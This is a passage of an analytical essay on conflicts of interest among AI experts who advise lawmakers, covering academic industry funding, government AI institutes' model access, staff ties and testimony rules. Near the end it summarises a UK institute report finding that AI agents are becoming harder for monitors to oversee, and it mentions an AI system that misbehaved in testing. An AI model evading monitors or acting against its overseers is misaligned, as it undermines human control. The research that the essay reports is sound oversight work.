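Cain was defending his own earlier result, but his point is fair, and Church and Kuang concede that punishment would work less well where bad advice is hard to identify. The coin jars are not very realistic either. The advisers were anonymous students, whereas a witness at a hearing has a reputation to protect and may face another witness who disagrees. Each set of experiments can hold for a different kind of claim. An expert who tells a committee how a public model scored on a test knows that others can repeat the test, so disclosure should do little harm and may make her more careful. But legislators also ask for many forecasts. If she predicts that a law will drive research abroad, years may pass before anyone can check, and even then she can blame something else.

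Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who hear an adviser disclose a tie can feel pressure to follow the advice anyway, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eases when they can decline without the adviser seeing. That is easy for a newspaper reader but may be harder for a junior staff member in a private briefing from a company.

In January 2002, the FDA began to require members of committees on specific products to state the type and value of each conflict, and whether it involved the drug's maker or a competitor. Lurie and colleagues found that compliance rose to 94 per cent or more on each item, while the rates of conflict and recusal hardly changed. The rule did not require members to name the competitor, and the share of conflicts disclosed with that name fell from 54 per cent to 1 per cent. Public records of this kind allowed Lurie and colleagues to compare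 ties with votes, and anyone who wanted to do the same for AI testimony would need a similar record.

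## University researchers with company money

AI research has no public record of ties like the one the FDA created for its committees. Anyone who wants to know how many professors take money from AI companies has to piece the answer together from CVs and paper acknowledgements, and the result depends heavily on what they count.

### Counting ties from public CVs

The best-known attempt came from two brothers, Mohamed Abdalla, then a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, and Moustafa Abdalla of Harvard Medical School. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) looked for ties between the 267 tenure-track research professors in the computer science departments of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley and 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. They searched each professor's published CV or website to see whether any of these companies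 had ever given the professor a grant or award, paid for any of their doctoral or postdoctoral training, or employed them, even as a consultant or an intern.

The brothers recorded each answer as yes, no or unknown. "Unknown" meant the professor had put too little online to judge. If a professor's CV listed no company award, they assumed it was complete and recorded a no. They set no time limit, so a small prize from decades ago counted as much as a large current grant.

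They chose the companies by asking other researchers which firms they considered "Big Tech". The list is short and predates Anthropic. Mohamed Abdalla argued in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020), that adding companies could only strengthen the conclusions, since it would turn up more ties.

The totals below come from the brothers' study. "Any tie" adds past jobs and student funding to direct grants and awards.

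| Professors | Tie counted | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes, as share of everyone | Yes, as share of those with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | Direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 29% | 52% |
| All computer science | Any tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 47% | 84% |
| Working on AI | Direct funding | 48 | 35 | 52 | 36% | 58% |
| Working on AI | Any tie | 75 | 10 | 50 | 56% | 88% |
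| Published on AI ethics | Direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 39% | 58% |
| Published on AI ethics | Any tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 65% | 97% |

The 77 professors who had received a company grant or award make up 29 per cent of the 267, or 52 per cent of the 149 whose funding the brothers could establish. The share among all 267 could be anywhere from 29 per cent, if none of the 118 professors with unknown funding ever had company money, to 73 per cent, if all of them did. The 52 per cent figure is a guess within that range, and is right for the whole group only if the 118 had company money as often as the others.

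Counting past jobs and student funding as well raises the range to between 47 and 91 per cent. A reader could fairly cite this study to say that a third of these professors have company ties or that nearly all of them do.

The figures for AI ethics matter most to a committee that wants advice on regulation, but they cover very few people. Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, a New Statesman interview with Mohamed Abdalla, repeated the claim that 58 per cent of AI ethics faculty (19 of 33) were looking to the companies for money. On the broader definition, 32 of the 49 who had published on AI ethics had a tie, one had none, and the status of the other 16 was unknown. A committee looking for an untied AI ethicist in these four departments would therefore have had between one and 17 people to choose from, or 2 to 35 per cent of the 49.

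Past ties of this kind would not keep anyone off a National Academies committee. The brothers did not report when each tie began or ended, so their study can't show how many professors had a conflict by that standard. They acknowledge that a student grant need not bias a professor ten years later, but they worry that years of friendly contact with companies make the companies' way of thinking about ethics seem natural. They also warn against applying the numbers to other universities, because company money tends to go to elite ones. Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google, so he would also have had a tie under the study's definition.

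### Newer counts

Later researchers have mostly studied natural language processing, the branch of AI that produced today's chatbots. Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room*, picked one author at random from each paper at the field's main conference in 2022 and searched for their CVs, which gave them 681 people. Of the professors with information online, 66 per cent had received company funding at some point. The share was 72 per cent in the United States, 69 per cent in China and 38 per cent in Europe.

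A legislature that wants a professor without company money should therefore have a better chance of finding one in Europe. That may change, because 65 per cent of students at European universities had held a company scholarship or internship, not far below the 81 per cent in the United States. Abdalla and colleagues caution that one conference can't establish a trend, and their figures, like the earlier ones, cover only people who put their history online. People with many ties may be less willing to do that, or they may be prouder of their awards and list them all.

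Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked author affiliations on 58,687 language-processing papers. About 28 per cent had at least one author at a company, and in 2024 more than a third did. For 2022 they found 36 per cent, while Abdalla and colleagues had found 14 per cent in much the same archive. Most of the gap probably comes from how the two teams defined a company. Abdalla and colleagues searched for the 100 largest technology firms on the New York Stock Exchange, which left out OpenAI, while Bosten and Kleinberg counted any business they could identify.

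Neither figure is a good measure of professors' ties to companies. A paper by four academics and one Google engineer counts as a company paper, but a professor who writes alone with a Google grant isn't counted. The grant may not appear in the paper either. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, does not require authors to disclose conflicts of interest. They suggest adding a checkbox to the submission form.

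The best evidence on how many ties go undisclosed comes from research on social media, which Google, Meta and Microsoft fund as well as AI research. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, took 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They searched public records for any author who had worked for, received money from or published with staff of Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years. They found such a tie for 49 per cent of the papers, but only 20 per cent contained anything that would let a reader identify one. UC Irvine reported the difference under the headline *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a tie.

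The most common tie was collaboration with company staff, which some academics would not regard as an interest. The result also looks milder when counted by author, because only 21 per cent of the 1,210 authors had any tie. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of company support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. But these were also the prominent people. Authors with three or more papers in these journals were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always had one. A reporter looking for the leading name in the field would probably call one of them.

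The true figures are probably higher. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could compare public funding data with CVs for the academics who had edited the papers, and only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in the public data. In an earlier paper, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), Bak-Coleman and co-authors attribute this lack of disclosure to the field's customs and suspect that researchers honestly think their ties are irrelevant to their work. That seems plausible but not very reassuring, since the doctors in the previous section were just as sure that their own ties didn't matter.

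### The comparison with tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla made their count as part of a larger argument that technology companies' funding of universities resembles what the tobacco industry did in the twentieth century.

In the early 1950s, magazines reported the link between smoking and lung cancer, and cigarette sales fell. The tobacco companies responded in 1954 with a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with health researchers. They also set up a council to fund independent scientists. By 1986, the council claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers.

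Internal documents that came out in lawsuits showed that this money improved the companies' image, gave them influence over universities, steered scientists towards some questions and away from others, and helped the companies find academics who would speak for them. Lawyers often chose the projects. They turned down proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive and funded research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Much of the science was good, and that helped the companies too. In a 1990 trial, a tobacco company's lawyers showed the jury a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

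The brothers then argue that technology companies were in a similar position in the late 2010s. Public opinion turned against them, legislators began to talk about regulation, and the companies started to fund research on AI ethics. The brothers give a modern parallel for each thing the tobacco money had bought. Leaked documents showed that Google had told its researchers to "strike a positive tone". At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent company affiliation. A former Google employee described using a professor to influence policy.

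The remaining premise is that money can bias research without anyone intending it. Professors need grants, so they adjust their projects to what a funder is likely to approve. The brothers conclude that people who study AI's effects on society should be financially independent of the companies, although company money may be acceptable for purely technical work. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Mohamed Abdalla said that public health researchers would not accept a conference on smoking policy paid for by cigarette makers, and that anyone who thinks AI is different should explain why.

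The brothers do not allege intent, which they cannot prove because no lawsuit has opened the technology companies' files as lawsuits opened the tobacco companies'. They accept that most people think the technology companies have done more good than harm, and that it is much harder to trace damage to a recommendation algorithm than a death to smoking. They also acknowledge that the companies often supply a tool that somebody else, such as a police force, decides how to use, and that academics can hardly study the companies' systems without access to them. The brothers admit that they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because colleagues had brushed off milder versions of the argument. Williams reports that some researchers welcomed the comparison and that academics at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial".

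The comparison with tobacco is weakest on the effects of the money. The brothers show that money flows through similar channels, but that would be true whether or not it distorted anything, and most of their examples of distortion are single incidents uncovered by journalists. Their count records who took money but not what those people later wrote or advised. The tobacco companies knew that their product killed people and paid to obscure that fact, and the brothers have no comparable evidence about AI.

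The claim that funding can bias research without bad intentions is much stronger, and the medical evidence on sponsorship supports it without the tobacco example. Google has relied on this claim itself. When the Campaign for Accountability criticised Google's funding of academics, the company cast doubt on the group's work because Oracle, a competitor, was one of the group's funders.

### What company-funded papers look like

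If company money changes AI research, published papers should show signs of it. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues sorted 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences by the funders thanked in their acknowledgements. They then compared how often other researchers cited each group and what each group cited. The share of papers with company funding rose from 0.6 per cent in 1998 to 11 per cent in 2020, then slipped to 9 per cent in 2022, when the data end.

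| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

The median company-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the median paper with public or nonprofit money. The medians are a better guide than Gnewuch and Ruas's misleading figures for highly cited papers, which are 12 per cent of company-funded papers, 4 per cent of those with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. These percentages come from dividing each group's h5-index by its number of papers. Company-funded papers had an h5-index of 570, meaning that 570 papers from a five-year period had at least 570 citations each, and 570 divided by 4,801 is 12 per cent. The 4 per cent is 893 divided by 25,190. A company-funded paper therefore needed only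 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a publicly funded one needed 893. The index also grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this method tends to give smaller groups higher percentages.

Even the real gap may have little to do with money. Companies can pick researchers who are already well known, and some company papers introduce tools, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch, that other researchers then have to cite. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and say that funding type accounts for 13.3 per cent of the variation. The share of variation is the square of the correlation, so the correct figure is just under 2 per cent.

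The "insularity" in the title is also slight. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than the average across the three groups. Papers with public funding and papers with no funding cited their own groups at rates even further above average. Company-funded papers also cited work that was about three months newer, with an average age of 4.8 years, against about 5 for papers without funding.

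So this study gives little reason to think that company money has cut AI research off from the rest of the field. But it does show that a committee or newsroom searching for experts by citation count will find company-funded researchers more often than their numbers would suggest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found the same pattern in social media research, where papers with company ties received about twice as much attention, including in news stories and policy documents.

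They also found a possible effect on the choice of topic. Company ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. Companies would presumably rather have people study their users than their products. But it's unclear from the data whether funding changed what researchers studied or went to researchers who were already interested in users. Either way, legislators will find more experts on users than on platforms, even if all of those experts are honest.

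### Dependence that a count of grants misses

Some of the closest ties are joint appointments, in which a professor keeps a university post and also works for a company. Abdalla and Abdalla mention the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, whose faculty has included a vice-president of Google and the heads of AI research groups at Uber and Nvidia. People with joint appointments are probably the most technically current academics, because they can see unreleased models and internal results. They also draw a company salary, often with shares, and have to keep the company's secrets. A committee should treat such a witness as a company employee, but the witness may appear in a hearing list or news story only as "professor".

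It is hard to tell how common these appointments are. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a study of 22 million scientific articles in which fewer than 5 per cent of authors with several affiliations listed both a university and a company. The share is probably higher in AI than in science as a whole, and the study counted only people who list both employers.

Professors also start companies. The University of Toronto's *In the Media* page reports that Sanja Fidler, an associate professor there, launched a startup that trains robots in AI-generated worlds and raised US$90 million. The university announced this, but a count of grants from large technology companies would miss it, even though a founder's stake can be worth far more than any grant. It is also harder to predict how such a stake might affect someone's policy views. A founder might oppose a strict AI law because of compliance costs, or support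 one that applied only to her largest competitors.

Computing credits are easy to overlook because no money changes hands. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who study company influence, disclose that two of them belong to a University of Washington centre that has received funding and cloud computing credits from Microsoft. Few people who need large computers will avoid such ties if these researchers could not.

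Researchers who need a company's data or models have a similar problem because they depend on the company for access. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, describes a dispute over a study of Facebook's algorithm, which Facebook had helped with. Critics argued that the company had changed the algorithm during the study and that this probably explained the results. The researchers stood by their findings but agreed that a different change might have produced different ones. They had no way to keep the algorithm from changing. A professor who tests a commercial AI model has the same problem if the company updates it during the test.

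Companies also fund universities themselves. According to the ADM+S Centre, Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, have together given hundreds of millions of dollars to more than 100 American colleges and universities. The *Fundraising Policy* of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) lists companies among the institute's possible donors. A professor whose CV shows no company money may still hesitate to criticise a firm that funds her institute. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that their search could not detect shares, board seats, most consulting or unrestricted gifts. In all these counts, finding a tie is therefore much stronger evidence than finding none.

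### Academics who refuse company money

A few academics avoid the problem by turning the money down. In November 2020, Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Ontario, applied for a Google award of up to $60,000. Weeks later Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's AI ethics team, left the company and said it had fired her over her research. Stark refused the award the following March, KTVZ reported in *Google wants to give researchers money*. FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness in algorithms, also suspended Google as a sponsor, according to Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit*.

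Some researchers refuse company money as a standing policy. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the AI Now Institute, which began at New York University, has stated that it takes no money from corporate donors, including technology companies. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to work outside the companies' influence. Biometric Update's *Big tech control over AI research* names the MacArthur and Ford foundations among DAIR's backers. Both institutes operate outside universities, which suggests that such a policy is awkward to maintain inside one.

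Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, publishes a statement of his funding. He told the Tech Transparency Project, for its report *Working the Refs*, that he was setting up an organisation through which academics could certify that they take no money likely to undermine trust in their research. According to the report, Google employees were the largest source of donations to his brief 2016 presidential campaign. Donations from employees are not company money, and it would be harsh to hold them against him, but they show how hard it is to have a record nobody can question.

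Stark and Lessig don't need large amounts of computing power for their research, and they can turn down company money and still keep up with their field. How much a professor who builds or tests AI systems would lose depends on what she refuses.

A researcher can do without a $60,000 grant fairly easily. It wouldn't come close to paying for training a frontier model, or entitle her to see a company's internal results. Without it, she can still learn what any outsider can from public models and small training experiments. Free credits are harder to give up because they determine how many experiments she can run. Joint appointments and early access are the hardest to refuse because they let her see the newest systems, and she can't buy that access. If she refuses all of these, she will often learn about a new model on the day the public does.

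A professor who turns down company money may hurt her students more than herself. Nearly three-quarters of the students in Abdalla and colleagues' sample had held a company scholarship or internship, and a laboratory that avoided both would struggle to recruit. Mohamed Abdalla told Williams that whoever acts first is the most likely to be harmed, because everyone else keeps taking the money.

The loss would matter to the public as well. Sayash Kapoor, who wrote a sceptical blog about AI with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, said in Town Topics' *PU Professor and His Graduate Student Join List of Most Influential People* (2023) that few people had both the capacity and the incentive to criticise the technology. Refusing company money protects that incentive, but it can gradually reduce researchers' capacity to criticise.

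Many academics think the sacrifice is unnecessary because company grants often come without conditions. Google's award to Stark was "no-strings-attached", and the National Academies' policy exempts such grants. This is a good answer to the charge that companies dictate results, but a weaker one to Abdalla and Abdalla, who argue that the company still chooses whom to fund and that applicants know it. Someone who hopes for a second grant has a reason to be careful, whatever the terms of the first. Nobody has shown how much this matters in AI, and a single unconditional grant that ended years ago seems a poor reason to reject a well-informed witness.

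The other common defence is that public money could never replace what companies give. That is hard to dispute for computing. Boston Consulting Group's *How universities lead AI research* (2026) describes the largest commitment to academic computing in American history, $457 million over ten years for a facility at the University of Texas at Austin. One of the largest cloud companies now spends about that much within weeks. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, reports in *Is Silicon Valley pricing academics out of AI research?* that academics often have to work with technology companies to get enough support.

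For ordinary grants, the defence is less convincing. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, public and nonprofit funders supported about five times as many papers as companies did. Giving $60,000 to each of the 900 or so American professors in CSET's minimum estimate would cost $54 million, not much more than the Texas facility costs for one year. Companies give some professors far more than $60,000, so these awards would not replace all company funding. But a government could probably free many academics from small company grants, even if it could never buy them a frontier model.

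Another proposal, from Mohamed Abdalla, is a central body that would collect company money and distribute it to universities, so that no professor depended on a particular firm. He told Williams that it could be done but that he was "not an optimist", because many senior computer scientists with company links would resist it. Private donors are another possible source of money. Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025) reports that Andy Konwinski put $100 million into a nonprofit that funds computer science research. Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, both of which sell AI products, so a professor who took his money instead of Google's would replace a company tie with a funder tie.

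## Staff of government AI institutes

Scientists at a government AI institute, a state body that tests advanced AI, don't need company grants or private donors for their salaries. Some of them examine new models before public release. Britain set up the first institute in November 2023, and by 2026 an international network of them had ten members, including Japan, Kenya and Singapore, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Lawmakers and journalists are most likely to hear about the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Commission's AI Office.

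### What the institutes do

The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It describes itself as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains how the institute's staff test AI models. They start with automated questions and tasks, which take a few days to run and one or two weeks to check and report. If the results look worrying, they spend another week or two on manual work, such as finding new ways around a model's safeguards. The most thorough tests take several weeks. In these, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and staff may compare people who use it with people who have only internet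 search.

Going by this timetable, the institute's few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 were enough to run the automated tests but probably not to check and report them properly, let alone run a trial with volunteers. The timetable predates 2025, though, and the institute's tools may have become faster since.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It tests commercial models, mainly for risks to national security, and works on best practices for the industry. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described it as "tiny".

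The EU AI Office tests AI models and also enforces the parts of the EU AI Act that cover general-purpose models. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but that included lawyers, economists and administrators. The Commission also invited bids that year for about €9 million of outside technical help, which suggests that it didn't expect its own staff to do all the testing.

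### Access before release

No British law requires a company to give the UK institute a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute relies on the companies' goodwill and that only new legislation could change this.

In September 2026 the institute found that the companies' goodwill might not be enough to get it access to new models. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies".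 Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The administration later dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is longer than the institute's automated tests take, so a company could have released a model during that time without British testing. The institute's access to models therefore depends both on the companies and on a foreign government that can pressure them.

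American access also depends on agreements with AI companies. CAISI's predecessor signed the first ones with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These let the government test models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

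These agreements are voluntary, but companies may find it hard to refuse. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company whose models the government can restrict in this way has good reason to cooperate with the government's testers.

Only the EU AI Office has a legal right of access to models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to investigate a systemic risk or to check compliance when a company's documents don't settle the question. Its power to enforce this began in August 2026. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the act's compute threshold, which may be during training. But the act doesn't make the company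 wait for an official test before releasing the model, so the AI Office may know that a powerful model is coming and still not see it before the public does.

| Institute | Parent body | Access before release | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Voluntary | No legal penalty |
| US CAISI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Voluntary agreements | No specific legal penalty, but possible political pressure |
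| EU AI Office | European Commission | Legal power to demand access, but no routine test before release | Fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Company ties

The institutes recruit from the companies they test, because few other employers have people with the right experience. Jade Leung, for years the UK institute's chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, the first head of AI safety at the American institute, previously ran a research team at OpenAI.

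People also leave the institutes for AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic, one of the two companies that had signed testing agreements with the institute while she ran it. There was nothing improper about the move, but it showed her staff that such jobs exist.

There seems to be no public count of where other former staff have gone. The closest comparison is Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, which followed 27 people who had managed the use of AI in US government departments. Most of them continued the careers they already had. They did not test models for dangerous abilities, so AI companies probably had less reason to recruit them than to recruit institute staff.

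Low government pay makes the prospect of a private-sector job more tempting. Transformer reports that the British government exempted the UK institute from the usual civil service pay limits to attract top talent. In 2025 the institute's job adverts offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a civil service salary and a technical allowance. That is generous for a government scientist, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it is still less than the private sector pays.

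Conflict-of-interest rules are stricter for these officials than for professors. British civil servants must declare shares whose value they could affect through their work, and must stay out of decisions that would affect their own investments. Ian Hogarth, an investor who became the institute's first chair, agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built the most capable models. In the United States, it is a crime for officials to work on a matter that would affect their own shares. When the matter concerns specific companies, the law has the same $15,000 exemption as the National Academies' policy. EU officials must tell their institution about any personal interest that could impair their independence, and the institution can take them off the matter.

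The rules on later jobs are less strict. British civil servants may need permission for a new job for up to two years after they leave, and the government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. The Commission has similar powers over its former staff. An American official can join an AI company the next day, but she can never represent it to the government on a specific matter in which she played a substantial part, such as a testing agreement. None of these rules applies when an official only hopes to get a job at a company.

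Companies also help fund research that the UK institute runs. The institute leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. The fund began in 2025 with £15 million, and its backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, which offered computing credits. In February 2026 the British government announced that the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million, about a fifth, from OpenAI. Microsoft also joined.

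The money goes to outside researchers, so it creates a clearer tie for them than for the institute's own staff. OpenAI said that its contribution would not influence which projects the fund chose. Even so, the institute now has a reason to keep the companies it tests happy as donors, as well as needing their models. The AI Security Institute also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, and its guide to testing describes evaluators as constructive partners to developers. Working closely with a company probably helps testers get its safeguards fixed, but it may also make them reluctant to embarrass the company in front of a committee.

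### State ties

The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, and the government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI's scientists can still run fair tests, but they work for a body instructed to defend the industry's interests abroad.

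*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months as director, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In November, ABC News found that CAISI still had no permanent leader, that it had stopped publishing its research and that its staff were reporting to the White House. Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026) gave a similar account. Lawmakers and journalists can't learn from research that CAISI doesn't publish, even if its scientists know as much as they did before.

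The UK institute publishes a lot, but it is also close to ministers. Until September 2026, Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. As adviser, she worked on economic growth as well as security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The AI minister thanked her for helping to establish AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract investment in data centres. She therefore oversaw the testing of companies' models while helping a government that wanted those companies to invest. She has since become the institute's vice-chair and an adviser to a government AI taskforce, and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

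Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help build a British industry of private AI testers, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They accept that this would need a political decision to widen the institute's mandate. The plan could produce more people who can test AI, but it would also give the institute an interest in the success of British testing firms. Its staff would then be less convincing witnesses on whether a law should require companies to hire such firms.

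### What staff may tell a legislature

British civil servants who appear before parliamentary committees follow Cabinet Office guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules. Under the 2014 edition, they give evidence on behalf of ministers and under their direction. They should be helpful and accurate, but they leave discussion of the merits of government policy to ministers and normally don't reveal the advice they have given. If a committee asks for a particular official, the minister should usually agree but may send someone else. Parliament has never approved the rules, and a committee can insist on hearing a named person, though committees usually accept the minister's choice.

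Suppose a minister tells MPs that a new model's safeguards are adequate, but a scientist at the institute has broken through them in an afternoon. If the institute has published her result, she can explain what she did, how long it took and how confident she is. If a committee member then asks whether the minister was wrong, she can repeat that her test defeated the safeguards, but she would have to leave it to the minister to say whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that is a policy question.

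Her position is much harder if the result is unpublished. It may be part of confidential advice, or the company may have shared the model on condition that the institute keep the details private. She would need permission to discuss it, and could offer to consult her department or ask to give evidence in private. The Civil Service Code forbids officials to mislead Parliament, so if an MP asks directly whether anyone at the institute got past the safeguards, she can decline to answer but cannot falsely say no. A committee that knows enough to ask that question will therefore learn more than one that asks whether the model is safe.

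If she believes the minister has misled Parliament, she can raise it inside her department and then with the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator. Whistleblowing law also protects some disclosures, but few scientists would want to rely on it in a dispute over how to interpret a test.

The US government can edit its scientists' testimony before Congress receives it. A CAISI scientist would send her written testimony through the Commerce Department to the Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the president's office. Under Circular A-19, the budget office checks agencies' testimony against the president's programme, gathers comments from other agencies and can ask for changes. If the administration opposes mandatory testing and her draft says that voluntary testing has missed serious flaws, she may have to remove that sentence or add reassurances around it.

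However, nobody can clear her spoken answers in advance. If a member of Congress asks what the tests found, she can answer truthfully, even if she then has to defend the administration's policy. American law has protected federal employees' right to give information to Congress since 1912. That right doesn't let them reveal classified material in public, and CAISI's new agreements provide for testing in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). She might therefore have to give some of her most important answers in a closed session.

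EU officials who appear before the European Parliament speak for the Commission. They may express personal views elsewhere, subject to a duty of loyalty. They may not disclose what they learn at work unless it is already public or they have permission. Before publishing anything about the EU's work, they must inform the Commission, which has 30 working days to object.

A select committee can at least summon a British scientist, but a journalist usually has to go through the department's press office. Civil servants need clearance before using official information in an interview or article. A reporter on a deadline may get a prepared statement instead of a conversation and have no chance to ask how the test worked.

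### What the institutes have told the public

The UK institute's report of December 2, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), is a good example of what its staff can offer. Eight of the institute's researchers examined how easily a monitor could catch an AI agent doing something it shouldn't. The monitor is often another AI model, which reads the agent's actions and written reasoning and can block an action before it does harm. The researchers found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute had expected when it warned about the problem in May.

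They based this on tests of models before release, which very few people outside the companies could have run. The institute depends on the companies for access to their models, but it still published a finding that was unwelcome to them. The researchers also mentioned an incident in the institute's own testing in which an AI system did not behave as intended. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a shorter account from the AI Security Institute, also covers what others have reported, so readers can compare.

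Two days earlier, MPs had heard the institute's views from the prime minister, Andy Burnham. He was being questioned by the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees, and read out two passages from a letter that the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had sent him the day before. The directors wrote that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they were highly uncertain about this. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript.

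The MPs asking the questions heard the passages Burnham had chosen, and the directors were not there to answer questions about them. But he asked the institute to publish the whole letter that afternoon, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Anyone could then read the rest, including a warning that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

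The letter also suited the government, because it gave Burnham a reason to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for its G20 presidency, as he had promised in September. The institute may benefit as well, since the latest Budget put another £500 million into a package that included testing frontier AI. This doesn't mean the directors exaggerated, and the December report supports their concern with separate evidence. But the episode doesn't show whether ministers would have been as quick to publish a letter that embarrassed them.

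### Advisers to governments

There is a strong case that the institutes' staff are the best-informed AI experts on the public payroll. Unlike a company's scientists, they can run the same test on unreleased models from several companies. They can also learn from security officials how criminals or hostile states might use the models, which few academics can.

Comparisons across companies can be useful to legislators. The UK institute found, for example, that the leading open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in most of 2025. A committee considering limits on a dangerous ability would want to know how soon anyone will be able to download a model that has it.

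The argument against relying on these scientists is that they work for governments, which legislatures and the press are supposed to hold to account. The UK institute describes its mission as equipping governments with an understanding of AI's risks. Ministers can ask it a question and get an answer within days, a right that opposition MPs don't have. Ministers also control its budget, and CAISI's silence shows how quickly the public can lose access to a government's findings.

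These experts seem well suited to answering factual questions about what a model did in a test, provided they can publish the evidence. They are much less suited to telling a committee whether the government's own AI policy is working, because their employer has a direct interest in the answer and the rules on testimony prevent them from giving a frank one.

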